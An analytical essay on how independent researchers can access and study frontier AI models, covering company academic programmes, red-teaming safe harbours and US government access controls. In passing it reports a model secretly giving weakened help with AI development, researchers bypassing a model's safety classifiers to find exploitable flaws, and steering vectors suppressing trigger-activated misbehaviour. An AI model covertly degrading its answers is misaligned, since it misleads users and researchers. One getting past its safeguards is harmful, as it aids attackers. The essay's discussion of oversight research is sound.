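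They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of what it costs to train a frontier model. That looks too low. When two models train on the same data, the computing required is roughly proportional to their size, so an analog should cost closer to 0.5% to 5% as much. An analog with 8 billion parameters would also fall below the proposed minimum size for any frontier model with more than 1.6 trillion parameters. A company could still afford an analog, so the main question is whether findings from the small model would apply to the large one.

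Upadhyay and colleagues cite two experiments with steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) found a vector that almost stopped a 0.5-billion-parameter model from misbehaving when a trigger appeared. They translated the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the misbehaviour fell from about 100% of cases to under 5%. Lee and colleagues (2025) moved vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model.

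These results are impressive, but the larger models were only about two to eight times the size of the smaller ones, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The experiments also show that a method transfers, but not that findings about the small model hold for the large one. A steering vector from the small model might control bias in the large one, but finding no bias in the small model wouldn't show that the large one had none. Translating a vector also requires access to the large model's activations, so outsiders would still depend on the company.

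Abilities that appear only in larger models are the hardest case. Anyone who studied only the smaller versions of GPT-3 would have concluded that the largest couldn't add three-digit numbers. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that abilities grow smoothly with size, but admit that a frontier model may behave in ways its analog doesn't and that research on transfer is at an early stage. They work at the company Martian, and one of them led the first of the two experiments, so more tests by other groups would be valuable.

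Analogs would be most useful for studying the effects of training data, because an analog learns from the same text as the large model. Researchers could check how well an analog substitutes for the large model by asking both the same questions. If the analog showed the same four-point gap between men and women as the hiring model, they could reasonably look inside it for the cause. The cause might still be different in the large model, but the company would have a specific explanation to test.

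### Are open-weight models a good enough substitute?

Many capable models are already open-weight, so researchers can get white-box access without waiting for analogs. For general questions about how language models work, these models are often better than a closed one because researchers can examine every activation, change whatever they like and publish all of it. Some practical findings also carry over to closed models. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from attacks developed on open models.

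Open models are much less useful for checking what a company says about its product. A closed model has its own training data, safety training and filters, and a researcher can't tell whether those work by studying an open model. The variable-binding problem also returns whenever closed models gain an ability that open ones lack.

Full access to a released model would still leave out the models a company uses internally. *Model access for third parties*, a forum post, calls the difference between what employees and outsiders can use the "model access gap" and predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. The post focuses mainly on giving outside safety researchers equally good AI to do research for them, but outsiders also can't study models they can't access.

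### Models that change or disappear

Suppose one team tests a model in January and finds a four-point gap between men and women, and another team repeats the test in June and finds none. The first result may have been chance, or the company may have improved the model or changed a filter. Neither team can tell which unless the company announces such changes, and most of the developers that Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed did not do so clearly enough.

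Companies could easily fix much of this by giving every version a permanent name and publishing the date of each change, including changes to filters. In 2023, OpenAI published a list matching the models in its papers to those on its API, which one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees called "hugely helpful". Researchers can partly protect themselves by asking the same control questions every day of a study. If the answers suddenly shift, something has probably changed, but researchers would miss a change that affects only other questions.

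The same problem can affect pre-release tests. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may keep changing a model during a 20-day evaluation and then release a different version from the one the evaluators tested. A longer evaluation makes this more likely, unless the company freezes the model or lets the evaluators repeat their main tests on the final version.

When a company retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can check earlier findings about it. Keeping every old model running would tie up expensive chips for a few users, but the company could store the weights and run a model again for a week when enough researchers ask. Researchers can keep their own copy of an open-weight model, so a study that others will need to repeat should use an open-weight model whenever the research question allows it.

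## What do companies offer universities, and on what terms?

In 2026 AI companies began giving university researchers much more access to their models, but nearly all of it is for using the models rather than studying them. OpenAI plans to give 200,000 scientists free subscriptions, and Anthropic has opened 10,000 places. Researchers who want to study the models can apply for about $1,000 in API credits and must follow the same rules as any other customer.

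| Programme | Who can get it | What they get | Use or study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, July 2026 | Researchers at selected research universities | OpenAI's top models for about a year, with four collaborators | Use |
| The same programme, November 2026 | Faculty and postdocs in seven fields | ChatGPT Plus for up to 12 months, with two collaborators | Use |
| Claude team plan for scientists | Small research groups | Free standard seats for 12 months | Use |
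| Anthropic's AI for Science | Academics and non-profits with projects Anthropic considers important | API credits | Use |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | People studying AI's safety or its effects on society | Up to $1,000 in API credits for 12 months | Study, from outputs |
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | People studying AI safety | Usually $1,000 in API credits | Study, from outputs |
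| Anthropic's usage-data pilot | Three research groups | Aggregate data on how people use Claude | Study |
| Anthropic's safety fellowship | People starting or continuing in AI safety research | Four months of funded work with a mentor | Study |

Google has also offered academics credits for its Gemini models, and it publishes smaller open-weight models called Gemma.

### OpenAI's free subscriptions

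OpenAI launched the largest of these programmes on 29 July 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promised 100,000 researchers free use of the company's frontier models through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Participants got GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and could each invite four colleagues from their own institution. Each person's access was worth about $200 a month, the price of a ChatGPT Pro subscription, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*.

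Only universities and colleges with a lot of research activity qualified, so the researcher at a Kansas college whom John Etchemendy worried about in 2020 might not have been eligible.

More than 13,000 people applied for OpenAI's 10,000 seats. With four colleagues each, they would have needed up to 65,000 seats, and only about 2,000 applications, or 15%, could have succeeded. On 10 August OpenAI said it would hold a lottery among the eligible applicants and put new applicants on a waiting list. It later added seats, and by November 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined.

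On 16 November OpenAI doubled its target. *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced 50,000 new grants, each for one researcher and up to two collaborators, so the round could reach 150,000 people. But these grants provide ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription with lower limits. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026), OpenAI says most people in the pilot would have stayed within the Plus limits anyway, so the change lets it support more teams.

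The new offer covers more people but is worth far less, both per team and in total. Five Pro subscriptions at $200 a month come to $12,000 a year. If Plus still costs $20 a month, as it did when OpenAI introduced it in 2023, three Plus subscriptions come to $720 a year. At those prices, a year of Pro for 100,000 people would have been worth $240 million, while a year of Plus for 150,000 is worth $36 million.

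This is a reasonable trade if most researchers don't notice the difference, but the heaviest users will. When OpenAI launched the programme, it reported that nearly 7% of requests from the top fifth of users in each field were for tasks that would take a person at least four hours, compared with 3.5% for everyone else. Those long tasks are presumably the most likely to run into a limit. Teams from the pilot, however, keep their original terms.

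OpenAI also dropped the lottery after feedback from researchers, and now awards grants in the order people apply. This doesn't seem fairer, because a queue favours people who hear early and are free to apply as soon as applications open. OpenAI did promise, though, to send eligible people on the waiting list their instructions beforehand.

The November rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* require applicants to be research faculty or postdocs who have published in the past three years. PhD students can't submit their own applications. Collaborators may come from a different university, which the July offer didn't allow. Sociologists and other social scientists are excluded because the seven eligible fields are biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics and physics.

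A computer scientist who studies AI can apply, but a ChatGPT subscription provides only the finished product, with its filters. Axios pointed out that the programme leaves out the weights and training data, the main things AI researchers have asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic say they restrict weights to help prevent misuse.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) opened 10,000 seats for a year, four weeks after OpenAI's offer. Standard seats are free, and premium seats with five times the usage limits cost $15 a month. Each lab can have one plan, which covers the lead researcher and up to 25 other members, according to a notice from the University of Rhode Island. This suits a large lab better than OpenAI's three seats do.

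The plan is for small groups whose university has no agreement with Anthropic, and the terms give Anthropic sole discretion over who qualifies. Anthropic may move a group back to the normal price if it has been inactive for 90 days. That seems sensible when other labs are waiting, but a field biologist could easily spend three months away from a desk.

Researchers with bigger projects can apply to AI for Science, which Anthropic started in May 2025 to give out API credits. By October 2026, the program and the team plan had together supported hundreds of projects, and the program was working with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups, according to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). DIGIT reports that Anthropic would give up to 50 projects using its Claude Science software as much as $30,000 each in credits. Anthropic limits the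 credits to its standard models.

### What the gifts cost, and whether they help

OpenAI says its subscriptions are part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside scientific research through 2027. That is over seven times what the NSF awarded for the NAIRR Operations Center, and OpenAI will spend it in less than half the time. The total includes $50 million for NextGenAI, an initiative for research institutions, and OpenAI's work with the Genesis Mission. As part of that work, OpenAI is giving about 2,000 researchers $4 million worth of access to Codex, its coding tool.

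The comparison with the NSF somewhat overstates OpenAI's contribution. A subscription priced at $200 may cost much less to provide, and *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how* (Constantin, 2026) linked the offer to cuts OpenAI had just made in the cost of running its agents. A lab also can't use a subscription to hire a student or buy a GPU. Still, OpenAI has to pay for the computing, and no law requires it to give any away.

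The companies' main argument is that the tools work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), OpenAI's study of its own pilot, covers more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists. The 251 participants surveyed estimated that work of the same quality would have taken them about 1.9 times as long without AI. The estimate was highest for writing research software, at 2.83 times, and lowest for research administration, at 1.35 times, according to 凤凰网's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study.

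R&D World quotes Stirling Churchman, a Harvard geneticist, as saying that she gave a model a scientific paper and had histograms for every tissue about ten minutes later. She said this in a video made by OpenAI, which presumably picked an example that went well, but many scientists could check a claim like hers by trying the same thing.

The figure of 1.9 is less reliable. Respondents were guessing how long they would have taken without AI, and people who applied for a free AI subscription probably already liked AI. Checking the output also takes time. In a survey on using the programme, 45.4% of respondents called this a difficulty, more than for any other difficulty. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for a clarification, check or revision after about a third of their requests. If respondents left some of that work out of their estimates, the true gain is smaller.

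OpenAI could have learned more by comparing what the lottery's winners and losers had written, coded or published by the following summer. Admitting 10,000 more researchers by November has weakened that comparison, and inviting people on the waiting list will weaken it further, but OpenAI could probably still compare the two groups' work from the first few months.

Even a perfect result would show that ChatGPT is good for science, which has little to do with whether scientists can check OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT.

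### Credits and fellowships for people who study AI

Researchers who study AI can apply to two older programmes. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits through its Researcher Access Program. It decides on applications every three months and prefers early-stage researchers who have little money. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a similar grant, usually of $1,000, for work on AI safety.

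A $1,000 grant can pay for a lot of testing. The hiring test with 1,000 pairs of CVs would have cost about $600 at early 2025 prices, and less than a dollar at the cheapest mid-2026 price. Long tests of AI agents would use up the grant much faster.

OpenAI's suggested topics include how models work "mechanistically" and whether researchers can extract knowledge hidden in them, but its credits apply only to publicly available models through the API. Anthropic's programme excludes non-public models, which it reserves for a few partners who test models before release, and doesn't cover fine-tuning. Anthropic gives sustainability as the reason, because it gets thousands of applications a month and sometimes thousands in a week. It doesn't explain its rejections.

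Anthropic has also tried sharing information about how people use its models, which none of the developers in Harrington and Vermeulen's 2024 review did. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of real Claude conversations. Anthropic collected the data with a tool meant to protect users' privacy, and the groups analysed the aggregate results.

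The groups could ask their own questions instead of relying on the ones Anthropic had chosen to answer. They couldn't check whether Anthropic had collected the data correctly, and three groups is a very small number. But letting outsiders see individual conversations would be a serious breach of privacy, so access like this is probably as much as a university can expect for this kind of data. Anthropic has invited other researchers to express interest.

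Safety fellowships give much more help to fewer people. In 2024, Anthropic planned its first one, which would give 10 to 15 people funding and a company mentor for six months. Gravityer's repost of the 2026 call for applications says that over 80% of the first group produced papers, including work on how one model can pass traits to another through seemingly unrelated data, and that over 40% then joined Anthropic full-time.

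Many fellows go on to work at Anthropic, which is good for them but less good for anyone hoping that the programme will build up independent expertise. During the fellowship, they also work on questions that fit Anthropic's research priorities. I don't think this is sinister, since some of them would otherwise not have worked on safety at all. But a university that loses its best safety student this way has one fewer person who can assess Anthropic from outside.

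### Tests that break the rules

Suppose a researcher wants to find out how easily criminals could get a closed model to write scam emails. The only way to test this is to ask the model for scam emails hundreds of times, with many different excuses, which makes the researcher's account look like a criminal's to the company.

Companies' terms of service generally forbid this kind of request, whatever its purpose. Anthropic tells researchers on its credit programme that they are not exempt from its usage policy, and that it will act whenever an organisation's prompts break the rules too often. It also advises research programmes with many members to share one account. If these policies work as written, one person testing safeguards could get the shared account suspended, cutting off colleagues who never broke a rule.

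Anthropic allows two ways around this. Someone already working closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption. Researchers who specialise in jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) can apply to a bug bounty that rewards finding weaknesses. A young academic in Lagos who knows nobody at Anthropic and wants to measure ordinary failures qualifies for neither.

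Losing an account halfway through can ruin a study. Researchers may also worry about legal risk, because US laws against unauthorised computer access and getting round technical protections don't clearly exempt someone who tricks a chatbot for research. A researcher who would probably win in court may still choose a different topic, particularly if the university's lawyers get involved.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a solution in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where many companies promise not to sue people who find flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. They wanted AI companies to make two promises:

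- **A legal safe harbour:** the company won't take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows its rules for disclosing problems.
- **A technical safe harbour:** the company won't suspend or ban researchers' accounts for that research.

The second is harder to keep because a company can't tell from a prompt whether a researcher is acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance. Failing that, they argued, a company should at least tell researchers why they were suspended and give them a fair appeal. They considered companies' own access programmes a poor substitute, because these had too little money, reached too narrow a group and let the company choose who could criticise it.

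Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI had already promised not to sue security researchers, and it extended that promise to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the promise's exact scope remained unclear. Through its credit programme, OpenAI also tells safety researchers to appeal if they think it has warned or suspended them by mistake. This is a step towards the technical safe harbour, but OpenAI doesn't promise a deadline or an independent reviewer for appeals.

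Anthropic's exemption for its employees' collaborators protects some people's accounts, as the technical safe harbour is meant to do. But Anthropic still chooses the researchers, a practice Longpre and colleagues wanted to end. Neither company lets universities vet researchers on its behalf for its credit programmes.

The companies have reasonable grounds for caution. A criminal would want an account that lets its user ask for anything, and some of the thousands of applicants to a programme like Anthropic's may not be who they claim to be. If universities did the vetting, the work would fall to people who already know the applicants. Universities might not be keen, though, because they would take some of the blame if an applicant turned out to be making malware. A trial with a few universities that already run ethics boards would show how much trouble this causes.

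### What companies learn from the researchers

The companies get information in return for the free access they give. OpenAI says it won't train models on participants' data by default, but it may study how they use ChatGPT and combine this with public data about them. For the study of 1,819 scientists, it sorted messages by topic automatically, and the research team looked only at the results, not the messages.

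Anthropic's programmes differ sharply on whether the company can train on users' data. The University of Rhode Island tells its staff that Anthropic won't use data from the team plan for training. But the rules of AI for Science, which Anthropic (2026) last updated in February, let the company train on everything researchers type and everything Claude answers, under a licence that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". A lab could use free team plan seats and free AI for Science credits in the same week, and a researcher could easily paste an unpublished result into the one that allows training by mistake.

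Some of the other rules are unusual for a research grant:

- Researchers confirm that their employer has agreed to the use of their data.
- They take part in Anthropic's surveys and interviews.
- They let Anthropic use their names and photographs in advertising, where the law allows it.
- They give up any claim over similarities between their application and material Anthropic may have developed.
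- They can't object if Anthropic cancels the programme.

Many competitions require entrants to waive claims over similar ideas, because organisers fear that those who lose will accuse them of theft. The waiver matters more here because Anthropic does its own research and may well be working on the same question as the applicant.

A dispute in mathematics shows why researchers care. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite under a smooth external force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026).

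The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been doing unpublished work on the problem with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about it. OpenAI denies having seen their work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, and OpenAI says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

A company's promise not to train on customers' prompts doesn't cover what its staff hear in conversation, and Buckmaster complains that OpenAI heard about the work. OpenAI may be right about the prompts, but outsiders can't check without its records. An independent reviewer could examine those records in confidence, but would find it much harder to establish what OpenAI's staff had heard.

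Even a rumour is now worth a lot. A mathematician who learned in 2020 that a rival had a promising method would still have needed months or years to make it work. With 10,000 agents, a company might need four days. This would be a problem even if OpenAI had behaved perfectly, because no researcher can be confident of keeping a head start. (Buckmaster and Alpöge did get a further result. In November they released a heavily AI-assisted proof of breakdown with no outside force, as Terence Tao reported that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.)

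Academics already show unpublished ideas to possible rivals when they submit a paper to a journal or apply for a grant. Journals and funders at least have rules about conflicts of interest, though people sometimes break them. OpenAI said in July that its strategy was not to try to solve all the important scientific problems itself. Six weeks later it published a solution to one of the most famous. This doesn't contradict the stated strategy, but a mathematician deciding what to type into ChatGPT might want a more specific promise.

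Until they get one, the safest option for a very valuable idea is to run an open-weight model on the university's own computers. It will be less capable than the best closed model, so many people will decide that the closed model's help is worth the risk.

### Depending on one supplier

Free subscriptions end after a year, and by then a lab may have built its routines around one. *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don’t Need AI Lock-In* (Smith, 2026) describes how this can happen to a whole university. Staff design workflows around one company's product, build custom assistants in it and connect it to other systems. After a few years, switching means undoing all of that. One of Smith's examples is UNSW Sydney, which is giving more than 80,000 students and staff ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for universities.

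Smith accepts universities buying commercial AI, which is often more secure and more fairly distributed when the university manages it. But he wants the university to control a layer between its users and the models, and set that layer's rules on identity, privacy and access to data, so that it can switch models. Education ministers meeting at UNESCO in September 2026 asked for something similar, including data that schools and universities can take with them when they leave a provider. UNSW says it is also developing an environment with several models.

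For a small lab, the cost after the free seats run out is manageable. University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* calculates that the free seats save a group of ten about $2,400 a year, so the group would then pay roughly that much. Moving the work is more of a nuisance. A Maryland lab that takes the offer gets a separate workspace from the engineering school's existing Claude plan, and files and conversations saved in one don't appear in the other. Moving to a competitor would presumably be harder than moving between two accounts with the same company.

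Companies can also change what a subscription includes. OpenAI reduced the usage allowance for new $200 Pro subscriptions and added a $500 plan, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Existing subscribers kept their old allowance only until 29 October 2026. A lab that had planned a year's work around the old limits would have had to pay more or scale back the work.

Competition gives labs some protection. OpenAI and Anthropic launched rival offers within a month of each other, and a lab that qualifies for both can try each for a year before it pays for either. This protection lasts as long as neither company gets far ahead of the other and researchers keep their code and data elsewhere.

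A university buying 80,000 accounts has considerable bargaining power, which a single researcher with a $1,000 grant lacks, and it could ask for more than a discount. It could request notice before a model changes, a promise not to suspend researchers whose tests its ethics board has approved, and token probabilities for people studying bias. These terms would cost the company much less than 80,000 subscriptions bring in, and they would let some of the university's researchers study the models as well as use them.

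## Who decides who may use the most capable models?

A university can bargain with a company only over models that the company is willing and allowed to sell. Until June 2026, AI companies alone decided who could use their most capable models. The US government now has a say too, through arrangements that it calls voluntary and has largely kept secret.

### Mythos and the first partner lists

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too risky to sell to everyone. Tom's Hardware reports that the model identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers.

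Anthropic gave companies and institutions access to Mythos through an invitation-only programme, Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. By early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak.

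OpenAI also shared GPT-2 with chosen partners in 2019, but it wanted them to study the model itself. Glasswing partners use Mythos to examine their own software. An academic who wanted to know how often Mythos raises false alarms had to rely on what Anthropic, its partners and government testers chose to publish.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with three steps:

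1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking ability.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) places the 30 days before public release, but in the order they come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait much longer.

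Developers don't have to take part, and Trump specified that nothing in this section of the order authorises a compulsory licence. Don Beyer, a sponsor of the House bill on NAIRR, criticised the order for leaving companies too free. Trump also specified that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a university that failed to become a trusted partner couldn't use it to appeal.

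In the order, Trump told officials to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for public bodies and essential services to get. He gave small banks, local utilities and rural hospitals as examples, but did not include universities. The order mentions researchers only as people with whom agencies may share test results "as appropriate".

### A limit that users could not see

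On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier blocked a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

Biologists could therefore use the new model for much of their work, but not for some of the questions closest to dangerous research. Anthropic expected the safeguards to block some harmless requests too. A virologist would probably run into these blocks much more often than an ecologist.

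Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety, that the model would give deliberately weakened help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. AI researchers who asked for such help would still get an answer, with no sign that the model had weakened it. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The average is a poor measure of the effect on individual users, because most never ask for such help and a few ask for it all day.

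Secretly weakening a model's answers is worse for research than openly refusing to answer. Suppose a university team had wanted to measure how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development. It would have recorded the weakened answers and concluded that the model was less capable than it was. If the model refuses openly, the team can at least report that it couldn't run the test.

Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that it would hamper people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had argued that keeping the limit hidden avoided helping the developers most willing to break its terms. On 10 June it apologised and said it would make the limit visible.

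The limit itself stayed, so Jeremy Howard's objection still applies. Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI and wrote about the GPT-2 dispute in 2019, pointed out that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else who tried.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department that required it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would turn both models off for every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

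| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Customers worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, once Anthropic restored their access |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | Approved US organisations |

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export law can apply inside the US because officials may treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export (a "deemed export").

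Because Anthropic cut off everyone's access, universities never had to carry out the directive as written. If the company had been able to check nationality, an American doctoral student could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian or Indian student in the same laboratory lost it. Their professor would then have had to exclude the foreign students from part of the project or move the whole group to an older model.

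Universities might also have had to help enforce the restrictions. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find out which foreign nationals can reach a restricted model, including through internal tools that send it requests automatically. That would be a big job for a university whose departments have each connected their own software to an API. Any future directive aimed at foreign nationals would raise the same problem.

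The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but the directive didn't describe the government's concern in enough detail for outsiders to compare the two sides.

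The government eased the controls on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". It lifted them for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, a large amount of compute for testing and research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Cybersecurity students are likely to notice, because their exercises consist mostly of finding flaws in programs.

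OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On 26 June it said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, at the government's request. The company said it didn't want such approval to become the long-term norm (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The restriction didn't last, and by the end of July OpenAI was offering academics free use of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

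Most academic work could continue during the suspension because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Planning around possible restrictions is harder. Phil Hill, who writes about educational technology, asked in On EdTech what happens if a model is available one semester and restricted the next. A course can switch models without much harm, but a study that compares students' results over a year may have to start again.

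Price can also shut universities out. In *The Fable of AI in Education*, Watkins described building something with Fable 5 during the few days it was available, and thought almost no campus could afford to do the same. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in team plans for a week and then charged extra for it. If the company applied the same rule to the free team seats it began giving scientists in August, those seats didn't include its best public model.

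### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the government and companies use to find and fix software flaws. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (17 July 2026) reported that the administration was also deciding which organisations could use the latest models. One anonymous source said that future partner lists would need explicit government approval, which left Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt.

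A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The official said any testing was "voluntary" and companies alone decided when and how widely to release a model. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* sided with CNBC's sources but relied on their account, so it adds no independent evidence.

The June order told the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs, but gave it no power over who gets a model. CNBC's source may have been describing the separate provision that lets officials help choose trusted partners, or a power the White House had added. Either way, the word "voluntary" is doubtful. The government had forced a company to withdraw its newest product five weeks earlier, which gave other developers a good reason to volunteer.

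Officials finished the framework for reviewing models on 1 August. They showed it to selected technology companies but did not publish it. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. The companies that had seen the framework could prepare for it, while others had to guess what it required.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release its AI framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, quotes their view that the government has "a fundamental responsibility" to share how it reviews models. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups warned that unaccountable decisions would probably reduce public trust in the government. They asked only for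 information, the lowest level on the IAP2 spectrum.

The non-profit Protect Democracy went to court on 1 September. It had asked in August for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). TechRadar reports that the group also wants the rules on access to frontier models and the contracts involved. The group's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) notes that the June order doesn't define "covered frontier models".

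The lawsuit has produced little so far. Reed (2026), in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*, reported on 1 November that the White House cyber office had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all, citing national security among other reasons.

Even Britain, a close ally of the United States, lost access for a time. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that in September the two companies were not going to let Britain's AI Security Institute test their new models. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. By 11 October the White House had reportedly reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). A British minister could raise the matter with Washington, but a university in Leeds or Nairobi could hardly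 do the same.

### Are there universities among the partners?

No one seems to have published a count of the universities among the trusted partners. Wingrove and Metz name only companies as Glasswing members, though Anthropic had first shared Mythos with "companies and institutions", which could include a few universities. Those that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A university might qualify through its hospital or its computer security centre, but a laboratory that only wanted to study the model wouldn't fit the description.

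Even companies were unsure how to get onto the White House's AI whitelist. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. A large company can send a lobbyist to Washington to ask about it. Most universities have someone who deals with the government, but a computer science department is unlikely to be that person's first priority.

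Universities outside the US had even less chance of access at first, because Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. The company said it was working with the government to restore access for its other domestic and international partners.

### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the pause would last until the company's filters against misuse improved. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

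Universities keep the models they already have, but Anthropic may still use new models internally, so a long pause would widen the gap between its staff and academics. Amodei also said that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. This answers a small part of Howard's objection, because Anthropic is limiting itself too, but two weeks is very short compared with a pause that has no end date.

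### The case for restricting access

Anthropic's case for Glasswing depends on timing. A company that learns of a flaw has to write a patch, test it and install it on millions of machines, while an attacker needs only one machine that still lacks it. If both get the same tool on the same day, the attacker has the easier job. A head start of a few weeks could let defenders fix the worst flaws first.

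This also explains why large companies got Mythos before universities. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw in its software, the update protects everyone who installs it. A university that finds a flaw in that software usually has to report it to the company and wait for a fix.

Criminals and spies use AI for attacks. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model and its own software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. The case supports the fear of misuse, but it also shows that attackers can do a lot without access to restricted models.

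How much time defenders gain depends on how quickly others catch up. On the day of CNBC's report, less than six weeks after Fable 5's release, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A model that catches up in general ability may still be worse at hacking, and RUSI thinks closed models still lead at the hardest kinds of exploitation. Defenders probably have months to prepare, so a restriction that lasts for years would need a different justification.

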